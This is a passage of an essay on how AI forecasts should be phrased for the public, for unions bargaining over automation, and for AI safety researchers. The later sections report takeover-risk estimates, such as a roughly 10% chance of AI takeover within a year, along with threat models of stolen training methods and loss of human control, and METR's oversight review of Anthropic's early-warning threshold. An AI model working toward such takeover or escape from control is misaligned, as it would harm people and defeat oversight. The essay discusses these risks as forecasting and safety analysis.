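Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given that much detail. They tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as whether governments would get involved. For smaller questions, they often had to pick something unlikely because every specific answer was unlikely. He thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that AI would end up with the kind of goals it has in the story.

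He also pointed out that always choosing the likeliest next step makes a story too calm. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, so a story that always follows the best guess will never include one. But the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, though adding more would have given critics more unlikely events to mock.

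Forecasters can reduce the confusion by giving the story and its main claim separate probabilities. They might write: "We think there is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029. This is one way it could happen, and the details are almost certainly wrong." Readers who don't believe the parts about the stolen model or the biological weapon can still consider the 40% estimate.

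### Putting numbers next to words

Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what their own phrase "serious possibility" meant, and ordinary readers disagree about such phrases even when the writer defines them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this with the IPCC's likelihood terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions in a table, and some saw the numerical range within the sentence.

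People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" (more than 90%) to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" (less than 10%) to mean a higher one. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the intended ones and made the terms easier to tell apart, whatever the reader's views. In 2014 Budescu and other colleagues reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

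A table of definitions at the back is therefore a poor substitute for a number in the sentence. This matters most for probabilities near 0 or 100%, where readers' estimates can shift furthest towards the middle. Calling a disaster "very unlikely" to mean 2% may alarm people more than intended, and calling it "very likely" to mean 95% may alarm them less. Including the number, as in "very unlikely (about 2%)", adds only two words.

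### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some people who want urgent action on AI think forecasters hedge far too much. They argue that politicians won't act quickly if every warning comes with a list of doubts, and that overconfidence mainly hurts forecasters' credibility with technical experts, whose opinions now matter less than those of voters and legislators. Others reply that some warnings are bound to look false, and that opponents will find it harder to use those warnings against forecasters who admitted the uncertainty at the start.

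The claim that only experts will notice looks doubtful after January 2026. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror write for the general public, and they were most interested in the apparent change of date.

Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty reduces readers' trust less than people fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five, with 5,780 participants in all, for *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and some with a verbal warning that it could be higher or lower. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from the verbal warnings, and numerical ranges had little effect on trust. One of the experiments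 tested readers of a real article on the BBC News website.

Those figures were about the present, and people may expect such figures to be fairly exact. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied predictions in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecast. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When one adviser gave certain advice and the other gave uncertain advice, people more often chose the second.

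Both sides of the argument about hedging have therefore confused sounding confident with claiming to know what will happen. An adviser can do the first without the second. "I'm not sure, but it could perhaps be around 2030" and "There is a 58% chance by the end of 2030" express about the same uncertainty, but an adviser who uses the first wording sounds as if they haven't done the work.

Forecasting a sports match is very different from warning about AI, and legislators may respond differently. A politician who wants to pass a bill may well prefer an expert who says disaster is certain. Still, nothing in these experiments suggests that forecasters would gain much trust by rounding 58% up to "will". A calibrated forecaster who did this would also be wrong 42% of the time.

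### The same year in another title

The AI Futures Project faced the choice again in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) subtitled their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After ...".

The text under it is more careful. All the team members now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They warn that they wrote the post quickly and it may contain errors, and they ask for corrections.

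This time the year matches what the team expects, which is an improvement on AI 2027. But the title doesn't mention that the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The post itself calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments and companies took that advice, the event in the title might not happen, and people who had read only the title would count the forecast as wrong. Until the summer of 2026, the team's published explanations implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some members were assuming there would be none.

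Readers could also take the "35–65%" for one person's uncertainty, though it appears to cover several people's different forecasts. Printing each forecaster's name beside their number would make the meaning clear.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked at the same evidence and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. The post still gives firm advice that doesn't depend on knowing the year. It says a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive later than 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027.

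### A headline, a sentence and a caption

The forecast about the banks can serve as a model. It gives a 58% chance by the end of 2030, with 2027 as the most likely single year. A headline has room for only one of these dates, and it should be the one with a deadline and a probability:

> 58% chance that AI will take most calls at three big US banks by end of 2030

The headline "AI to take over bank calls in 2027" would attract more readers, but the forecaster thinks there is only a 20% chance this will happen.

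The main sentence of the article should give the event in full, with the chance that it doesn't happen in time:

> It is more likely than not (58%) that by 31 December 2030 at least three of the five largest US banks will have stated in public filings that AI handles most of their customer calls without a human. There is a 42% chance that this will happen later or never.

Here the words and the number appear together, so readers don't have to guess what probability "more likely than not" means. If the forecast assumed that no new law would restrict automated calls, that condition would belong in this sentence too.

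People copy graphs without the article around them, so the caption has to make sense alone. It should name the forecaster, give the date of the forecast and explain the tallest bar, which most readers will look at first. It can also mention the median, so that nobody has to work it out:

> This chart shows Maria Jensen's forecast, made on 5 December 2026, of the year when a third large US bank will first report that AI handles most of its customer calls. The tallest single-year bar is for 2027, which has only a 20% chance. The median is 2030. The separate bar on the right shows the 42% chance of "after 2030 or never".

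The graph itself needs to show the bar on the right at its full height. If it stopped at 2030, the bars would get steadily shorter from left to right, and it would look as though Jensen expected the change in 2027 and was only allowing for a short delay.

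## Making predictions useful to unions

A union that represents some of the bank workers in Maria Jensen's forecast would need to see the forecast before bargaining starts. If its leaders read it a month after signing a four-year contract, they can't do much in response, because the contract has already fixed pay and conditions until it expires.

The last negotiations at SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, show how early a forecast needs to come out to influence a union's proposals. The union's film and television contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). In 2025, the union began holding meetings to ask members what they wanted. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says these meetings produced "a very long list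 of proposals". Talks with the studios opened in February 2026 and ended in a deal on 2 May. A forecast published in April would have been too late to add much to the list, and members will probably not draw up another until 2029.

The studios had asked for four years instead of the usual three. A longer contract gives the technology more time to change before the union can bargain again. An event with a 6% chance of happening each year has a 17% chance of happening during a three-year contract and a 22% chance during a four-year one.

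With enough warning, a union can ask for several protections. A consent clause bars the employer from copying a worker's voice or face without permission. A pay clause makes the employer compensate workers, or pay into their benefit fund, when AI does work they would have done. A retraining clause prepares workers for other jobs. A notice clause makes the employer tell the union before it introduces a system, and often bargain over it too. A notice clause is sensible when the date is uncertain, because it requires little of the employer until it plans to introduce a system. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief written with union partners, reports that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI.

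A contract binds only the employers who sign it, so unions also lobby for laws. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA was the biggest supporter of a New York law that makes advertisers disclose when a person in an ad is AI-generated. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Advertisers strongly opposed the bill when legislators debated it in 2025, but the governor signed it that December, and it took effect in June 2026. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports that California's governor signed a similar bill in September, also with the union's backing. Unions may therefore need as much advance notice to get a law passed as to negotiate a contract clause.

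### When a clause is worth its price

Employers usually want something in return for a new clause, such as a smaller pay rise. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution, can help a union decide whether to accept. It should take the precaution when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. Suppose a clause costs each member $400 in other concessions and would prevent a loss of $4,000. The threshold is 400/4,000, or 10%. If the probability is 20%, members without the clause would lose $800 on average, so giving up $400 is a good trade. But four times in five the harm won't happen, and members will have paid for a clause they never used.

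The rule pays off only on average. A union that bought ten such clauses against ten unrelated risks would spend $4,000 per member and expect to prevent $8,000 in losses, but there would still be about an 11% chance that it never needed any of them. Union leaders should explain this before members vote on the contract, or an unused clause will look like a blunder at the next negotiation.

The threshold is higher if the clause protects members only partly. If severance pay would cover half of the $4,000, the clause prevents a $2,000 loss and the threshold rises to 20%, so a 20% prediction only just breaks even. The $4,000 may also be an average in which one member in ten loses $40,000 and the rest lose nothing. Most people would pay something extra to avoid the risk of being that member, which is a reason to accept the clause at a somewhat lower probability.

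The prediction must also give the probability that the harm itself will occur during the contract. A 20% chance that AI will be able to do a job by 2030 doesn't mean a 20% chance that the employer will cut the job by then. The probability doesn't have to be precise. A union with a threshold of 10% would make the same decision at 15% as at 40%, so a forecast of 15% to 40% is enough for it to decide.

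A union can sometimes benefit when the employer disagrees with the forecast. Suppose a contract clause would make the employer pay each member $4,000 if the event happened. An employer who thinks the event has a 5% chance expects to pay $200 per member, while a union that thinks it has a 20% chance expects to receive $800 per member. If the union gives up something worth between $200 and $800 per member in exchange for the clause, both sides will think they have gained. This is a reason to bargain early, while the employer still thinks the event is unlikely, although the film studios didn't reason this way in 2026.

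### The 47% figure

The best-known claims about AI and jobs are hard to use with this rule because they don't include a probability of harm. The most famous, from *The Future of Employment* by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), is that 47% of American workers were in "high risk" occupations. With a group of machine-learning experts, Frey and Osborne read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They trained a statistical model on these labels and nine features of the jobs, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, then used it to score 702 occupations. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) explains that occupations counted as high risk if they scored 0.7 or more.

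A score of 0.7 means the model estimates a 70% chance that the researchers would have labelled the occupation automatable, not a 70% chance that the job will disappear. The score can therefore be only as good as the researchers' labels, and Coelli and Borland doubt some of them. For example, the researchers labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the official task list for those jobs includes interviewing staff and interpreting how well an organisation is doing.

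Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their figure covered jobs that computers could potentially do after some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace high-risk occupations "relatively soon", so some readers understandably took the figure for a forecast.

Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot* told readers that 47% of the 702 occupations were at high risk, when the figure was a share of workers. The 47% claim had reached the labour movement by April 2014, when *Automation threatens 47 percent of U.S. jobs* (Goldstein, 2014) called it a "wakeup call". Eight years later, the think tank ITIF (2022) treated it as a failed forecast of job losses. ITIF found a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's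 risk score and the jobs it had lost, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job losses.

Coelli and Borland's test was fairer to the original paper. They asked only whether the scores helped explain which occupations grew and which shrank between 2013 and 2018. Once they had sorted jobs by how routine they were and whether they were manual, as economists already did, the scores explained nothing more. This result matters more to a union than whether 47% was too high, because a union would have used the ranking to decide which members to protect first.

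Frey told the New Statesman that he hadn't expected so much attention. The interview's headline gave his view that trade unions would be more important than ever in an automated future (Dunn, 2023, *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

### Amodei's warning and the Senate's 100 million jobs

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability. His range of dates, from May 2026 to May 2030, is wide enough to cover two contracts at many workplaces, so a union couldn't tell which negotiation to prepare for.

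Others have since changed the claim by repeating it loosely. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes it as applying to half of all white-collar jobs. A union of experienced accountants would prepare very differently for that than for a warning about new graduates.

Amodei's warning also appears in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's labour committee (HELP). According to its subtitle, AI and automation "could destroy nearly 100 million" American jobs in a decade, or roughly three in five. The staff got this number by asking ChatGPT to read the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. ChatGPT predicted that the technology could replace 83% of customer service representatives, 64%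 of accountants and 40% of registered nurses.

The staff explained the method in the summary, acknowledged "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and called the result one potential future in which companies push ahead aggressively. But the table beneath gives the number of fast-food and counter workers replaced as 3,310,372, which is precise enough to look like a measurement. The method resembles Frey and Osborne's, with a chatbot in place of the experts. Both estimate what machines could do, but not how likely employers are to use them. If a union negotiator relied on the figure, the employer could ask ChatGPT the same question and respond with a smaller one.

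Other parts of the report would be more useful in a negotiation. It quotes JPMorgan Chase's expectation that it will cut operations staff by 10% in the coming years, and Amazon's message to staff that AI would reduce its corporate workforce. Both statements are about a specific employer and group of workers, and they come from the people who will make the decision. A forecaster could turn either into a checkable prediction by adding a date and a probability.

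### What has happened to jobs so far

The employment data don't yet show anything like these losses. In October 2025, Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* cited Yale Budget Lab researchers who had found no clear disruption to the American labour market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT appeared. A year later, Todd's review of AI forecasts still found no large effect on employment. So unemployment did not reach 10% in the first year and a half after Amodei's warning, though he gave himself until 2030.

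Employers have cited AI when laying off tens of thousands of workers, according to Mills Rodrigo. That is a small number in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Some of the employers who cited AI may also have used it as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

Expert forecasts from 2026 also give little support to claims that entry-level hiring will collapse. The LEAP panel's median expert expects newcomers' share of hiring at the biggest technology companies to stay about the same. The number of entry-level jobs could still fall if these companies hired fewer people overall.

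National averages can hide large losses in one occupation. Axios described data from the freelancing site Upwork suggesting that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while increasing demand for people who could use AI well. A union whose members mostly do that kind of repetitive work has reason to worry even if total employment is rising.

### What the actors' union won

SAG-AFTRA has bargained over AI more publicly than almost any other union. In 2023 its members went on strike for nearly four months, partly over AI. They won the right to informed consent and fair pay when a studio makes a digital replica, a computer copy of a performer's voice or appearance. Kay (2023) reported that the whole deal was worth more than $1 billion in pay rises and benefit funding. SAG-AFTRA said 78% of voting members approved it.

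The 2023 contract also had a notice clause for synthetic performers, AI-generated characters who look like real people but aren't copies of anyone. Producers who wanted to use one had to tell the union and bargain over it, though the clause didn't set a price. The union therefore already had some protection when Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025.

In the 2026 talks, the union wanted a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the fee was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. By the arithmetic above, the studios should have been willing to sell the union protection against an event they thought unlikely.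 They may have worried more about setting a precedent that other unions would copy, or about a rule that would be hard to remove once they wanted to use the technology.

The two sides agreed on a test instead. The studios stated they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain. If they break these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned. Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects each case to take about a month, and he argues that the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers from using synthetic performers.

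It is too early to say whether he is right. A producer can budget for a known fee and carry on, but can't budget for an unpredictable award. If the first arbitrator accepts a weak reason, however, the clause will deter hardly anyone. Three AI-generated features reached cinemas between October and December 2026, and the contract lasts until mid-2030, so studios may soon be using synthetic performers.

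The union had already won something close to a Tilly tax in advertising. Under the 2025 commercials contract, as SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarises it, an advertiser who uses a synthetic performer on camera alongside a human must pay one and a half session fees into the union's benefit funds, plus contributions and any applicable fees for showing the ad. If no human performer appears on camera, the two sides negotiate the amount. Advertisers may not use a synthetic performer mainly to save money, and those who do must pay the funds everything a human would have earned. These payments support members' benefits in general but don't replace the income of the actor who would have got the part.

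The 2026 film and television contract also added smaller protections. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need a performer's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. Studios can't use replicas to replace performers during a strike. If they license performances to an outside company to train a public AI system, they must tell the union. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that turnout was only 19%.

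We can't tell whether these clauses passed the cost-loss test, because the union hasn't published what it gave up for them. Members got a 7% raise in the first year of the 2023 deal and get 3% a year under the new one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes 3% as a return to normal after a strike, so the union didn't accept the smaller raises in exchange for the AI terms.

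### Why unions disagree about AI

The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions with nearly 15 million members, published its principles on AI in October 2025. It asked for human review of automated decisions, openness about what data employers collect, a ban on using AI surveillance against unions, and proper retraining. Axios linked the principles to AI leaders' predictions of huge job losses. But most of the demands would make sense even if those predictions were wrong, since a worker can already lose shifts because of a faulty scheduling program.

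At its convention in June 2026, the federation passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between working people and "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits". Its president, Liz Shuler, told Mueller in an interview for Semafor that unions would concentrate on state legislatures, where she saw more chance of progress than in Washington, and would make AI an issue in the midterm and presidential elections. She said she would not support a moratorium on data centres.

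Her answer reflects the interests of the building trades. Private non-residential construction spending excluding data centres fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, while data-centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Mills Rodrigo reports that one electricians' local in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of the boom. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* quotes the head of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, who thinks "we can build data centers responsibly".

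Other unions take different positions. The president of an office workers' union argued in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers opposes a national moratorium and works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers. In *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Arria (2026) reports that some leaders who embrace AI face objections from their members.

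The same forecast can be bad news for one union and good news for another, which forecasters will miss if they write as if all unions feared the same thing. If AI will soon do most office work, office workers need protection, but electricians can expect more work building data centres. Electricians have more to fear from an AI bust. An apprenticeship takes several years, so a union deciding how many apprentices to accept could use a prediction such as "a 25% chance that monthly spending on data-centre construction will fall below $3 billion by the end of 2028".

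Many union members also have reasons to distrust what AI companies tell them about the future. Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, told the AFL-CIO convention that workers had heard for far too long that technology would make their jobs easier, and that the people promising this wanted to replace them. Predictions of mass job losses raise a different problem, because AI companies can profit from making their products sound powerful, and employers can use the same predictions to push for lower pay by threatening to automate sooner if workers refuse.

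A forecaster can reduce this distrust by relying less on company leaders and more on evidence that members can check. Call-centre workers, for example, know which calls the new system handles and which it passes back to them, sometimes perhaps months before the company reports it to investors.

### Whether any union has acted on a stated probability

There is no good public evidence that any union has changed its demands because of a stated probability. The AFL-CIO's principles come closest to a response to predictions, but those predictions had no probabilities. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, praised members for "preparing for change before it arrives", which describes planning ahead but not how likely anyone thought the change was.

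Negotiators may still use probabilities in private. They have good reason to keep them secret, because an employer who learns that the union puts a 60% probability on a threat also learns roughly how much the union would concede for protection against it. A union that commissions a forecast might therefore prefer not to publish it until the contract is signed. An independent forecaster can publish immediately, but the employer will read the forecast too.

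Forecasters have also offered unions little they could use. The actors needed to know whether studios would hire fewer of them, but Manifold's question is about whether AI can make a film from one request. The question is otherwise relevant, because its deadline falls within the actors' contract and the traders' 26% is well above the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

### A template for a union

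A prediction for a union should name the occupation, the task that AI might take over, the date, the probability, the contract it affects and the early signs. The example below concerns Northline, an invented phone company. It gives separate probabilities for AI doing the task and for the company cutting jobs, because only the probability of job cuts belongs in the cost-loss rule.

The union is considering a clause that guarantees six months' notice, retraining and severance pay, at a cost of $300 per member in other concessions. If Northline cuts a fifth of the jobs and each person affected loses $25,000, the average loss is $5,000 per member. The union thinks the clause would prevent 60% of that loss, or $3,000 per member, so the clause is worth its cost if the probability of the cuts is above 10%.

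| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Occupation | Customer service representatives at Northline who belong to the union |
| Task | Answering questions about bills, which takes up about 40% of their working time |
| Date | 31 December 2028 for the task; 30 June 2030 for the jobs |
| Probability | 35% that AI will handle at least half of billing calls without a human by the first date, according to Northline's figures. 15% that Northline will have cut at least a fifth of these jobs by the second date, compared with June 2027, and given AI as a reason in writing |
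| Contract cycle | The current contract ends on 30 June 2027, and the next will probably last three years. Members submit proposals in January 2027, so they need the forecast by December 2026 |
| Early signs before bargaining | If Northline starts testing AI on billing calls, raise the 15% to 25%. If it cancels its contract with its AI supplier, lower it to 7% and stop asking for the clause at this price |
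| Early signs after signing | Northline stops replacing representatives who leave, or members notice that they are getting only the difficult calls. Start retraining before the formal notice arrives |

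## Making predictions useful to AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems under human control and to find out what those systems can do before they cause harm. They often have to commit to work years ahead, and a good result is of little use if it comes too late. Predictions can help them decide which projects to start, which tests to build first, and when to ask companies or governments to slow down.

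### Short projects and long ones

Suppose a researcher can start either a one-year project worth 10 or a four-year project worth 25, in whatever units they use to compare projects. Each is useless if a certain milestone, such as AI taking over AI research, comes before they finish. The researcher gives the milestone a 10% chance of coming within one year and a 65% chance of coming within four. The expected values are

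one-year project: 10 × (1 − 0.10) = 9

four-year project: 25 × (1 − 0.65) = 8.75

so the short project wins narrowly. If the chance within four years is 50% instead, the long project is worth 12.5 and wins easily. The two projects are equal at 64%, so the researcher only needs to know which side of 64% the probability is on.

Expecting a milestone earlier lowers the value of both projects, so it doesn't always favour the shorter one. Suppose the researcher now gives the milestone a 55% chance of coming within one year and an 80% chance within four. The short project is then worth 4.5 and the long one 5. This researcher thinks the milestone will come either very soon or much later. If it doesn't come in the first year, there is a 44% chance (0.20/0.45) that it won't come in the next three either. The long project is worth more whenever that chance is above 40% (10/25). A median date isn't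 enough to choose between the projects, so a forecaster writing for researchers should give probabilities for at least two deadlines.

The calculation assumes that the researcher has only one good short project. If a new one worth 10 units came along every year, doing four in a row would be worth more than the long project under all three forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the long project produces nothing until the end. If 5 of its 25 units came after the first year, it would be worth 11.5 even under the first forecast (5 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.35), so it may be better to split up a long project than to abandon it.

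The forecast should be for the milestone that would make the project useless. Mowshowitz lists several that people mix up when they talk about "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible AI takeover. A tool that helps human researchers supervise AI assistants might be useless once AI takes over AI research, while a draft treaty could still matter as long as human decisions can change the outcome.

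### Which tests to build first

A test is most useful if it is ready before models have the ability it measures. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey did little to support it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of the research itself, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

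That warning would soon have been useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later.

A researcher who expects AI to speed up AI research within a year should therefore work on measuring that speed-up before working on tests of more distant abilities. Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, which is another reason not to wait.

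### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a second report, which changed many people's forecasts. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

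METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

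METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. News coverage soon omitted some of these qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

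Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The necessary speed-up keeps rising because the easiest improvements come first, and Cotra guesses that it is now around ten times.

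Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which is close, but METR had warned about this kind of self-report in its earlier review. Cotra's result also assumes that work and computing power matter equally. If work mattered twice as much, the range would be roughly three to five instead of four to nine.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published three updates in 2026 that show how its numbers moved. Two of them forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed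 Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method in August. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assumed that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need u = 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

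log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's report came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. The team mainly blamed the model but hadn't worked out what was wrong with it.

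The team's new date for a superhuman AI researcher, 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, comes from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that AI's research judgment keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
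| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median); later if they must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all of them rely on Anthropic's internal figures and METR's analysis of those figures. An error in either could move most of the dates in the same direction.

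The team called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The team argued that AI companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

It was reasonable for the forecasters to update again when METR reported, because an outside estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself. Some people thought they should have updated sooner, and there was already evidence for doing so. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that AI companies' staff had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and that a document about Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

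### What other people expected

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was also worried about the next year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking as a private citizen, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies don't take precautions that would slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. These numbers are about different events under different conditions, so anyone who quotes one should state the event and the condition.

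Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks securing the algorithms would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and that he says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If superintelligence might arrive within a year, companies that wait for a clearer sign may not have time to fix their security. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

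Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had changed his own mind over the previous three months. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He was persuaded by METR's report and by the speed of progress in mathematics, where an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, and that much of AI research can be checked. For instance, a researcher can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen.

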